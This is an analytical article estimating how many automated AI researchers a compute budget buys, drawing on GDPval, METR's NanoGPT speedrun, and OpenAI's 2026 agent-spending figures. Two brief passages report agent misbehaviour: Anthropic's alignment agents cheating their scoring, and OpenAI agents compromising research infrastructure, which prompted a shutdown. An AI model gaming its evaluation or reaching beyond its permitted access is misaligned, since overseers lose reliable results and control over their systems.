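A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 8.4 tokens per second. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, each of those tokens takes about 120 trillion operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 500 billion operations per token. Under the brain method, one human token therefore counts as more than 200 GPT-5 tokens, but only on the assumption that an operation in a chip achieves as much as an operation in a brain.

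No one knows whether that is true, and the brain's computing power is hard to estimate. If it were ten times higher than estimated, the same compute would run a tenth as many workers. The method is useful because it doesn't depend on how any particular model behaves, so people can apply it to future AI systems that do everything a person can. Some economic models refine it by letting the computation needed vary from task to task.

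The brain method has a serious defect for a lab deciding how many agents to run. If engineers halve the computation a model needs per token, the lab can run about twice as many agents on the same chips, but the method's estimate stays the same.

### Subtracting failures and checking

All of these counts are gross figures. Some attempts fail, and someone has to find out which. Patwardhan and colleagues, in *GDPval* (2025), worked out what this does to the time saved. They compared AI models with experienced professionals on 220 office tasks, which took the professionals 404 minutes on average. If a person lets the model try first, checks the result and redoes the work when it isn't good enough, then:

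**expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − success rate) × human time**

GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per task and the professionals needed 404, so GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But checking its work took 109 minutes, and graders preferred that work only 39% of the time. If the professionals tried GPT-5 once and did the task themselves when it failed, the expected time would be 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, making them only 1.12 times as fast. If they kept asking for new attempts until one succeeded, they would need 291 minutes and be 1.39 times as fast, assuming every attempt has the same chance of success. An agent that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing, although a person can also improve the instructions after seeing what went wrong.

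The same reasoning corrects a count of workers. Leaving out the model's own running time, which is short:

**net researcher-equivalents = gross researcher-equivalents × (success rate − checking time as a share of human time)**

For GPT-5 on office tasks, the factor is 0.39 − 0.27 = 0.12, so 100 gross workers save the labour of 12 people. The table applies the formula to OpenAI's success rates on research tasks. OpenAI hasn't published checking times, so the 5% checking time is an assumption and the 27% comes from *GDPval*.

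| Research task | Success rate | Net workers per 100, no checking | Checking takes 5% of human time | Checking takes 27% of human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% | 79 | 74 | 52 |
| Tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 46 | 41 | 19 |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 35% | 35 | 30 | 8 |
| Writing code to serve models | 25% | 25 | 20 | −2 |

In the bottom right corner, the agents take up more of people's time than they save. Skipping the checks to save time is risky because, as TechRadar notes, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

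Checking also limits how many agents people can supervise. If every workday of AI labour needs 27% of a workday of checking, the roughly 10,000 employees of the frontier labs could check the output of about 37,000 AI workers, provided they did nothing else. Labs could use seven million AI workers only if software did nearly all the checking. Software can fairly easily check whether a program runs faster, but checking an agent's explanation of why a training run went wrong is much harder to automate.

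The result depends heavily on what counts as success. Other experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing entries in *GDPval* as bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the professional's version. If every acceptable entry counts as a success, the success rate rises from 39% to about 82%, and 100 gross workers save the labour of 55 people instead of 12. But the formula leaves out the extra harm from the roughly 3% of failures that were catastrophic. In research, a false result that nobody notices can waste months of experiments.

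### Why office work is a poor guide

*GDPval* tasks come with detailed instructions and all the necessary files. GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were cut to 42% of their original length, mainly because it struggled to work out what context it needed. AI researchers often have to start with even less. A research idea also needs an experiment to show whether it is any good, while an office task usually ends with a document.

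The count also depends on whether the people an AI would replace already use AI. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, ran the open model GLM 5.2 on the same 220 tasks. It saved an average of 1.64 hours per task compared with experts working alone. Experts who used AI took about 23% less time than those working alone, and GLM 5.2 matched their work only about half as often. Compared with the AI-assisted experts, it saved less than 0.6 hours per task, a 65% smaller saving. Researchers at leading labs already use agents throughout the day, so an automated researcher has to replace someone who works with AI, and a count based on unassisted people would be too high.

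### Measurements on AI research

METR has made the most direct attempt to compare agents with human AI researchers. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction takes a person about 16 hours, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's assessment of the code.

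METR then let agents work on the problem for up to five days, with 32 chips for experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, equal to 24 and 16 hours of human work. Some of these gains came from tricks that wouldn't be useful elsewhere, such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, which leaves 14 hours for Opus 4.8 and 8 for GPT-5.5. Five days of continuous running is 15 agent-workdays, so each agent-workday replaced between half an hour and an hour of human research.

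GPT-5 made no progress. Its apparent improvements disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Epoch AI had converted GPT-5's tokens into 7 million workers, and either token method would still have counted its run as human work.

The exchange rate also changes during a run. Agents find the easy improvements early and then slow down, while people continue at a fairly steady pace, so an agent is the better buy only up to a certain budget, which METR calls the expenditure horizon. At METR's assumed wage, the horizon equaled 22 hours of a researcher's pay for Opus 4.8 and 15 hours for GPT-5.5. These figures depend on METR's estimate of how long people take to achieve a 1% gain. If people took about four times as long as estimated, Opus 4.8's horizon would be 96 hours of pay, and if they took less than half as long, it would be under an hour.

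Human research time is also hard to measure. The two contestants reported an average of 24 hours for each of six improvements. But one of them had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That adds 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records, so including it would more than double the estimate of human effort.

METR's agents ran many experiments, probably inefficiently. METR didn't test people and agents working together, and the models it tested are no longer the latest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

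Anthropic got a much better result in 2026 on a different problem, training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full potential. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people closed 23% of the gap in seven days. Nine Claude agents then raised that to 97% in five more days, over a combined 800 hours of running time.

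Nobody knows how long people would have needed to reach 97%, but at their original pace, the remaining 74 percentage points would have taken them 45 workdays. The agents used 100 agent-workdays, so each agent-workday would have replaced about three and a half hours of human research. Progress usually slows as a gap closes, so people might have needed longer, and each agent-workday would then have replaced more. But the agents found ways to cheat the scoring, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain didn't carry over to Anthropic's production models. Measured by usable results, the agents may have replaced very little human research. Anthropic's claim that automated research is practical covers only problems where progress is easy to score.

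OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would add 0.2 to 0.4 researcher-equivalents per human researcher at the NanoGPT rate, and about 1.4 at the rate from Anthropic's experiment. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. If OpenAI's agents were three times as fast as people and succeeded 46% of the time, they would add about 4 researcher-equivalents per human researcher, before subtracting the time people spend checking their work.

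## What automated research work costs in 2026

In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. OpenAI published these figures in November, in an update to its September report. The two reports are the best public evidence of what a leading lab spends on automated research work, though converting their figures into an hourly price takes some care.

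### How much OpenAI's researchers use

The August figures below come from OpenAI's first report, the October figures from its second, and the September figures from TechRadar.

| Agent use per day, at list prices | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The tallies cover most agent use but miss some because the tools change so quickly.

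The median researcher at OpenAI uses $2,400 worth of agents a day, or $624,000 over a year of 260 working days. That is about twice the $300,000 that METR regards as a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. If OpenAI's margin is 80%, which is Dwarkesh's guess for Anthropic's Fable model, serving those agents would cost OpenAI about $125,000 a year.

Any such figure soon goes out of date because use is growing so fast. Emberson analysed the same spending for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, and that rate fits the fourfold rise in the median between mid-August and October. Growth was almost as fast earlier. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that the median user in research produced 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, which works out to a doubling about every five weeks.

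Running time has grown too, by about 2.6-fold once OpenAI's two figures are put on the same basis. In mid-August its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The newer figure is 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, which Infobae specifies is per calendar day. People work about five days in seven, so that is about 8 per human workday.

May's figure supports this reading. Infobae reports an elevenfold increase since May, so agents ran for about 0.5 workdays per researcher per calendar day that month, or 0.7 per human workday. That fits OpenAI's statement that before June its agents ran for less time in total than its people worked.

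By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and more than a tenth were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

The success rate of this work is harder to determine. In March, agents completed without help 23% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46%, and their success on longer tasks had grown even faster. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcomes and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose the classifier can judge 80 of 100 sessions and finds that 46% of those, or 37, succeeded. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 37%, if the other 20 all failed, to 57%, if they all succeeded.

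The averages also combine very different jobs. Agents successfully answered 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of their attempts to build environments for training and testing models succeeded.

OpenAI's staff want the agents. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model over a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. In another survey, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep the agents for three months. But researchers presumably don't pay for tokens themselves, so heavy use doesn't prove that every dollar spent on them is worthwhile.

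### A floor for the price of an agent-hour

The running-time figure is an average, so to get a price per hour we need average spending as well. OpenAI gives only two percentiles, but these are enough to set a lower limit. Everyone in the top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. Everyone between the median and the 90th percentile, another 40% of researchers, used at least $2,400. The lower half could have used nothing. Therefore:

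**mean ≥ 0.1 × $23,000 + 0.4 × $2,400 + 0.5 × $0 = $3,260 per researcher per day**

Dividing by 5.7 agent-workdays gives about $570 per agent-workday, or $71 an hour.

This works only if the spending and running time cover the same people over the same days. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes the 5.7 as an average per researcher, which is what the calculation needs. The figure appears alongside October's spending and seems to be for the same month. If it isn't, the error could be large, because when use doubles every month, a two-week gap changes the figure by about 40%.

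A bigger concern is that running time is measured per calendar day, but the spending figures may be averages over working days only. In that case, $3,260 per working day is about $2,330 per calendar day, and the floor falls to about $410 per agent-workday, or $51 an hour. Because it is unclear how OpenAI averaged its spending, $51 is the safer floor.

The true average is probably much higher, since the calculation assumes that the top tenth each spent exactly $23,000 and the bottom half spent nothing. Spending that varies this much often follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the amounts form a bell curve. A lognormal curve through OpenAI's two percentiles has a mean of about $11,400 a day, which would put the cost of an agent-hour at $180 to $250, depending again on which days the spending covers. I wouldn't rely on this estimate, because it depends heavily on a few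 extreme users. On the same curve, one researcher in a hundred spends over $145,000 a day.

The number of agents in use gives a rough check. More than a tenth of researchers ran at least 16 agents at once at their peak. If someone who spent $23,000 a day kept 16 agents running day and night, each agent-hour cost about $60. If the agents ran for only eight hours a day, each agent-hour cost about $180. A plausible list price is therefore around $100 per agent-hour, though it could be much lower or higher.

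The price per hour also seems to be rising. For August, the same method gives mean spending of at least $940 a day, or $38 per agent-hour if that is per working day. The same calculation for October gives at least $51 per agent-hour, about a third more. Researchers may have switched to more expensive models or given their agents longer jobs with more text to read. This is weak evidence of a rise, though, because both figures are lower bounds, and a lower bound can rise more than the average does.

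### Why some agents cost $6 an hour

One run in MirrorCode, Epoch AI's benchmark of long programming tasks, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, or about $6 an hour. That is less than an eighth of the lower floor for OpenAI.

The price of an agent-hour varies, however, with the number of tokens the agent reads and writes and with what the model's owner charges for them. The typical coding request that Quilici and colleagues measured had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. If all but 1,000 of the input tokens are already cached, and the price per million tokens is $0.50 for cached input, $5 for new input and $25 for output, each request costs about six cents. An agent that makes a request every 37 seconds then costs about $6 an hour, and one that makes a request every three seconds costs about $71.

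An agent can easily be that slow if it spends much of its time waiting for programs to run. METR saw this in its tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. When METR let agents run several experiments at once, they waited less, and their token cost per hour roughly doubled even though token prices stayed the same.

Sub-agents can also make each recorded hour look more expensive. OpenAI includes them when it counts how many agents a researcher runs at once, but if its running-time figure leaves them out, their tokens add to the bill without adding hours. OpenAI's researchers also have access to the newest models, which usually have higher prices, and may pay extra for speed.

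The published costs of two research projects fall between these extremes. METR spent up to $10,000 on each of its five-day NanoGPT runs, or about $83 an hour. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on chips for experiments, which leaves $8 to $25 an hour for tokens.

Anthropic used nine Claude agents as automated alignment researchers to work on training a strong model with a weaker teacher. They cost about $18,000 for 800 hours, or about $22 an hour, including the experiments.

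| Work | Tokens, per agent-hour | Tokens and experiments, per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's MirrorCode run | $6 | no training experiments |
| METR's NanoGPT runs | $8 to $25 | about $83 |
| Anthropic's alignment agents | | $22 |
| OpenAI's researchers, October | at least $51 to $71 | |

A low hourly price doesn't guarantee good value. Anthropic's agents narrowed the performance gap at a cost of about $240 per percentage point. The two people who had worked on the problem earlier cost about $730 per point, at the $150 hourly wage METR uses. By this measure the agents cost about a third as much, but their method did not carry over to Anthropic's production models.

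METR's agents were far worse value. A person would have needed about 14 hours to make Opus 4.8's usable improvements, so if the run used its full $10,000, it cost about $700 per hour of human work replaced. GPT-5.5's usable improvements would have taken a person eight hours, which works out to $1,250 per hour for the same spending.

### When people become the better buy

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget above which people are better value than an agent. To find it, METR had to put a price on human progress in the speedrun. An AI model read the code of every record and estimated that a 1% improvement took about 10 hours. Contestants recalled spending 58% more time than the model estimated for the same records, so METR scaled the estimates up to about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500 per 1%.

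METR then started six models from record 78 of the contest, when training took 85.56 seconds. Each agent could choose its own experiments and measure its results any number of times. METR later remeasured the agents' solutions, because the best of many noisy scores is often just luck.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest and GPT-5.5 came next, at $2,300.

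At $2,500 per 1%, a horizon of $3,300 means that Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.3% faster after spending that much. It reached only about 1.5% by the end of the run, so the last $6,700 bought roughly 0.2 percentage points, for which people would have charged about $500. METR's software prompted the agents to keep working because they tend to stop too early, but stopping early would have been sensible here.

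A lab should usually stop using the agent well before the horizon. For example, an agent might make a program 0.8% faster for its first $500, another 0.2% faster for the next $1,000, and then find nothing more. People would cost $2,000 and $500 to achieve the same gains. The horizon is $2,500, the spending at which people would match the agent's total gain of 1%. But the lab saves the most by switching to people after the first $500, when it has saved $1,500. Paying the agent for the second improvement as well would reduce the saving to $1,000. METR calls the largest possible saving the agent's "cost saving" and considers it a better measure of economic value than the horizon, though harder to estimate.

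Even the ranking of the models depends on how much it costs people to make the same progress. If people could deliver a 1% improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 and GPT-5.5's would be $160. The human cost varies widely in practice. Early in the contest, when people were mostly copying known techniques, each 1% cost about $200 of their time. Original ideas took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% as borrowed ones.

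METR also charged the agents for their chips but ignored the contestants' chip costs, which it considered small. One contestant set 18 records on about $3,000 of computing, mostly by running one experiment at a time on a single chip. GPT-5.5, by contrast, tried about 650 variants, many of them small adjustments to the same few settings. METR thinks that making the agents more economical would not extend their horizons much, because they are limited by a shortage of good ideas.

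Even $3,300 is small next to the roughly $250,000 of human time that METR estimates went into the contest over two years. A lab with many separate problems could spend a few hundred dollars of agent time on each and collect the easy improvements. Running the agents again on the same problem would add little, since they would mostly find the same improvements.

NanoGPT is a favourable test in some ways, because success has a single measure, a trial takes under two minutes, and progress comes in many small steps. METR's method would need far more data to find a horizon on a problem where people make no progress for months and then have a breakthrough. There would be no horizon if an agent's returns stopped falling faster than a person's. The agent would then be the better buy at any budget, and METR notes that many labs would call that automated AI research if it held across the field.

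### Costs outside the token bill

An agent's bill includes the tokens it uses on failed attempts, but not the time people spend finding out those attempts failed. The table below shows how much that time matters. It assumes that a person costs $150 an hour, that an agent costs $71 an hour and works three times as fast, and that the person checks the result and redoes the task if the agent failed. The success rates are OpenAI's, and the checking times are the 5% and 27% of human time from the last section.

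| Task | Success rate | Person alone | Agent first, 5% checking | Agent first, 27% checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 46% | $450 | $337 | $436 |
| 6 hours | 35% | $900 | $772 | $970 |

For the three-hour task, the agent's tokens cost only $71. Most of the remaining cost is the person's time, because more than half of the attempts fail. With quick checks, the lab saves a quarter of the cost of the shorter task and a seventh of the cost of the longer one. With slow checks, it saves almost nothing on the shorter task and loses money on the longer one.

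Under the same assumptions and with quick checks, an agent is worth using if it costs less than about $185 an hour on the three-hour task or $135 an hour on the six-hour one. At the lognormal estimate of $180 to $250 an hour, an outside customer paying list prices would lose money on the longer task and save little or nothing on the shorter one. OpenAI would save money on both if its serving cost were a fifth of the list price. The calculation slightly understates the value of agents, because a failed attempt may contain work that the person can use.

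Review can be expensive even when the work is good. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with versions that a computer can check. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others. It withdrew the three because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that relied on it. Most AI research has no such formal check, so people have to read the code, repeat the experiment or trust the agent.

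At Anthropic, too, every task the company measured had at least some human supervision. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, meaning it did most of a task after a general instruction while a person supervised.

Agents also save some human time. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help colleagues with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year because agents can now solve many of those problems, and OpenAI says one team has stopped holding the sessions. Comparing agent costs with the wages of the people who use them leaves out this saving.

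Labs also have to monitor their agents. *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news report, describes an OpenAI statement that monitoring can use about 20% as much compute as the inference it checks. If the list-price tally leaves monitoring out, adding 20% raises the floor from $51–$71 an hour to $61–$85.

Inadequate monitoring can cost much more. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions, and teams had to rebuild their workflows to fit them. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The time its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with much of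 the growth after the incident. Only part of that work concerns research agents, so not all of it should be added to their cost.

Experiments may be the largest expense. In most of METR's runs, chip time for experiments cost between $2 and $9 for every dollar spent on tokens. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. However, eWeek points out that the company also had much more compute available, so agents may not have caused the increase.

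The speedrun is about as cheap as AI experiments get. METR told its agents to confirm a promising change with eight training runs, which take about 1.5 H100-hours in total and cost a few dollars. By contrast, METR notes that when a lab changes how it trains its largest models, the effect may not be clear until the lab has spent millions of dollars on training.

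## How many automated researchers a budget buys, and how the number changes

The number of agents an organisation can afford follows from a short formula:

**N = sB ÷ c**

*N* is the number of agents running at any moment, *B* is the yearly compute budget, *s* is the share of it spent on running agents, and *c* is the yearly cost of one agent that never pauses. Epoch AI's MirrorCode agent cost just under $6 an hour, or about $50,000 over the 8,760 hours of a year. The lower bound for OpenAI's agents in October was a little over $71 an hour, or about $626,000 a year.

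Anthropic, an example of a lab with a large budget, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. In Dean's forecast, a leading lab uses 6% of its compute to run research agents, which would be about $2.4 billion a year for Anthropic.

| Yearly spending on agents | Agents at $6 an hour | Agents at $71 an hour |
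|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20 | 1.6 |
| $100 million | 2,000 | 160 |
| $2.4 billion | 48,000 | 3,800 |

One published bill falls between the two columns. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran 100 agents for $1.3 million a month. That is about $156,000 per agent per year, so $2.4 billion would buy about 15,000 agents. The article also gives an optimised cost of $300,000 a month, or $36,000 per agent per year, which is below the cheaper column. If the agents were idle for part of the month, running them nonstop would have cost more.

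Within OpenAI, agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, equivalent to 1.9 agents running nonstop. At $626,000 per agent per year, that is about $1.2 million a year for each researcher, so $2.4 billion at list prices would cover agents for about 2,000 researchers. Since $71 an hour is a minimum, the budget may cover far fewer.

### From agents to researcher-equivalents

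A lab that runs its own model pays the serving cost, which can be far below the list price. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT models have a gross margin of 50%. At that margin, the $2.4 billion would buy 7,700 agents instead of 3,800. Dwarkesh guesses a margin of 80% for Anthropic's Fable, at which the same money would buy 19,000. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of each agent, a given budget buys a sixth fewer.

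Agents can also run nonstop. One that does works 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents on frontier models, which by this conversion would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. By the same conversion, 3,800 agents work the hours of 16,000 people.

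How much research they do in those hours is much less certain. The table applies three rates from the earlier sections to the 3,800 agents.

| Basis for the rate | Researcher-equivalents per nonstop agent | Total for 3,800 agents |
|---|---|---|
| METR's NanoGPT runs | 0.26 to 0.53 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Anthropic's alignment agents | 1.8 | 7,000 |
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks | 5.2 | 20,000 |

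The last row assumes that agents work three times as fast as people, succeed 46% of the time, and need checking that takes 5% of the time a person would have spent on the task:

**4.2 × 3 × (0.46 − 0.05) ≈ 5.2**

Even with such quick checks, about 2,400 people would have to review the agents' work full-time. The first two rows come from single research problems with easily measured results. METR's agents also cost less than $71 an hour to run, so the same money would have bought more of them.

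The 48,000 agents at $6 an hour wouldn't necessarily do twelve times as much research as the 3,800 at $71, because the cheap ones may spend much of each hour waiting. To compare them fairly, a lab would need to know the cost per finished task.

Most agents don't run nonstop. Most of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once at their daily peak, but the average over the whole day is 1.9. A customer who pays by the token pays nothing while an agent is idle, and can run three agents for eight hours a day for the price of one that runs around the clock. A lab that rents its chips by the year pays for them overnight too, so it has a reason to queue long jobs for the night or use the chips for training runs.

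### What makes an agent cheaper to run

In the short run, the number of agents depends most on the choice of model. By Stewart's figures, the chips shipped through 2027 could run as few as 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5 or as many as 1.9 billion on the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. A lab could run at least 30 times as many agents by switching to the cheaper model, but they would be less capable.

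Better chips reduce the cost more slowly. In Epoch AI's comparison of chip prices, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and performs about 200 times as well. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, or roughly 1.5-fold a year.

New chips serve agents better than their rated arithmetic suggests. Li found that all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 could run 4.6 times as many agents as those sold by a year earlier, while their total peak 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The same amount of rated arithmetic could therefore serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6 figure, based on uncertainty about chip sales.

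The B300 and GB300 provided about 47% of the 2026 capacity, the B200 and GB200 26%, and Google's TPU v7 about 14%. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If sales keep growing at that rate, the annual growth of total capacity will gradually fall towards 3.3-fold.

The hardware cost of each agent falls only if capacity grows faster than spending on chips. If the world had also spent 4.6 times as much on chips, that cost would have stayed the same.

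Software changes can take effect on chips a lab already has. OpenAI credits one of its models with cutting serving costs by 20%, which lets the same budget run 25% more agents. The Tribune reports that further software changes made OpenAI's token generation over 15% more efficient. OpenAI has also designed its own chip, Jalapeño, which at its peak generated 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as the commercial systems in the same test. OpenAI planned to start using it by the end of 2026. How much money the chip saves will depend on what it costs to make as well as how much electricity it uses.

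### The falling cost of a fixed level of performance

Better models may offer the largest saving, because a small new model can often do what only a large one could before. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over three years. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. The average drop is much slower, at about 47% a quarter, which reduces the cost to about a thirteenth after a year (0.53⁴).

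| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13-fold |
| Game-based puzzles | 39% to 43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50% to 52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| When a model first reaches the score | 66% | 75-fold |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Part of the early price drop would then come from lower profit margins, which saves money for customers but not for a lab that runs its own model.

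Other estimates vary even more. An older Epoch AI analysis found that the price per token fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. The cost per question is a better guide, because a model that is cheap per token can still be expensive to use if it writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer to a mathematics problem fell 24.5-fold a year on the MATH 500 benchmark but only 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024.

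If the average rate applied to research agents, in a year $2.4 billion would buy the equivalent of about 50,000 of today's $71-an-hour agents, up from 3,800 now. Some of the gain might come from agents finishing sooner rather than costing less per hour. In that case, *N* would rise by less than 13-fold, and each agent would do more work.

Research may well get cheaper more slowly than this. Exam questions are short and have known answers, while research agents read long histories, run programs and often fail. Mira, a reader commenting on the article, expected the cost of open-ended work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because it includes retries, checking and a person's final approval. Cheaper tokens don't make people check faster, and checking is already the larger expense in some of the examples above.

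Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, but Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that such tuning can't explain the whole decline. Another reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so subsidies may explain some of the fall in prices. Roodman and Bye consider their numbers reasonably representative but not exact.

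### Why the bills keep rising

OpenAI's researchers have spent more on AI as it has become cheaper. On OpenAI's chart, as Willison (2026) describes it, the median researcher's daily spending on agents was about $50 in April and $150 in June. It stayed near that level into July, then rose to about $600 by late August and $2,400 by October, 48 times April's figure. If prices for a fixed level of performance fell at the average rate, a researcher who wanted only what April's agents could do would have paid about $14 a day in October.

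Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this spending doubles roughly every month. The estimate, published in early October, comes from curves whose growth rate can change at certain dates, because a single rate would fit the flat stretch in early summer poorly. It agrees well with the 48-fold rise from April to October, which is between five and six doublings in six months. Growth among typical users may already be slowing. OpenAI reports that median spending rose 62% between September and October, a rate that would double it about every six weeks, while spending at the 90th percentile rose 105%.

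Researchers spend more partly because they switch to the newest model instead of buying last year's performance at a discount. Willison's best guess is that spending jumped in late July because OpenAI's staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

In May 2026, users could save money by choosing a less capable model. Kimi K2.6, which performed about as well on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities as GPT-5 had the previous August, cost $4 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newer model, cost 7.5 times as much. But new models aren't always more expensive. At its release, GPT-4o cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as GPT-4.

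A more capable model also makes it worthwhile to hand over longer jobs, and OpenAI has seen its researchers do so. Longer jobs involve longer texts, which make each token more expensive to produce. The average request on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, has about 6,000 input tokens. Requests from coding agents average around 25,000, and a long session can reach several hundred thousand.

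Researchers also run more agents for more hours. OpenAI's agents ran for about eleven times as many hours per researcher in October as in May. Median spending grew at least sixteenfold over the same months, so the extra hours seem to explain much of the rise, and a higher cost per hour the rest. Software can start a hundred agents at once, as Steinberger's did, so usage isn't limited by how many questions a person can type into a chatbot in a day.

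Lower prices can raise total spending by making more jobs worth giving to an agent. Suppose a lab pays $100 to have an agent look for the cause of a failed training run, and does this only for its 50 largest failed runs. If the price falls to $10, the lab might do it for all 2,000 of its failed runs, and its bill would rise from $5,000 to $20,000.

### Whether the world can supply enough tokens

A lab can give priority to a small group like OpenAI's researchers. For users overall, Epoch AI has compared the number of tokens that chips can produce with the number people want. It estimates that supply, for a fixed model and length of text, grows about 3.4-fold a year. Total arithmetic capacity is growing at that rate and total memory bandwidth at 4.1-fold a year, and the slower of the two limits growth in the long run. This is a longer-term trend for one model, so it needn't match Li's 4.6-fold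 figure for a single year in which much better chips arrived.

Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens that Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and so has a worldwide total compiled by the research firm Exponential View. For the level of demand, Epoch AI looked at heavy users of coding agents:

1. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per person per day.
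2. Apple reportedly lets some engineers use $300 of tokens a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6.
3. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and about 47% of those in a 2025 survey used AI daily.
4. If all the daily users matched Meta's or Apple's rate, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

Supply depends on how much text each request contains. The table starts from Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It then applies 3.4-fold growth to supply and tenfold growth to demand.

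| Input per request | Supply, tokens per second | Years until low demand exceeds it | Years until high demand exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 0.8 | already exceeded |

A shortage could therefore be years away or already here. Research agents are closest to the bottom row because they work with long texts, but reusing stored text lets chips serve more agents than these estimates suggest. The table leaves out the other 60% of computing power and every use of AI except coding. Epoch AI warns that nobody knows how large the models behind today's demand are. As small models improve, some users will switch to them, which would ease the pressure on supply.

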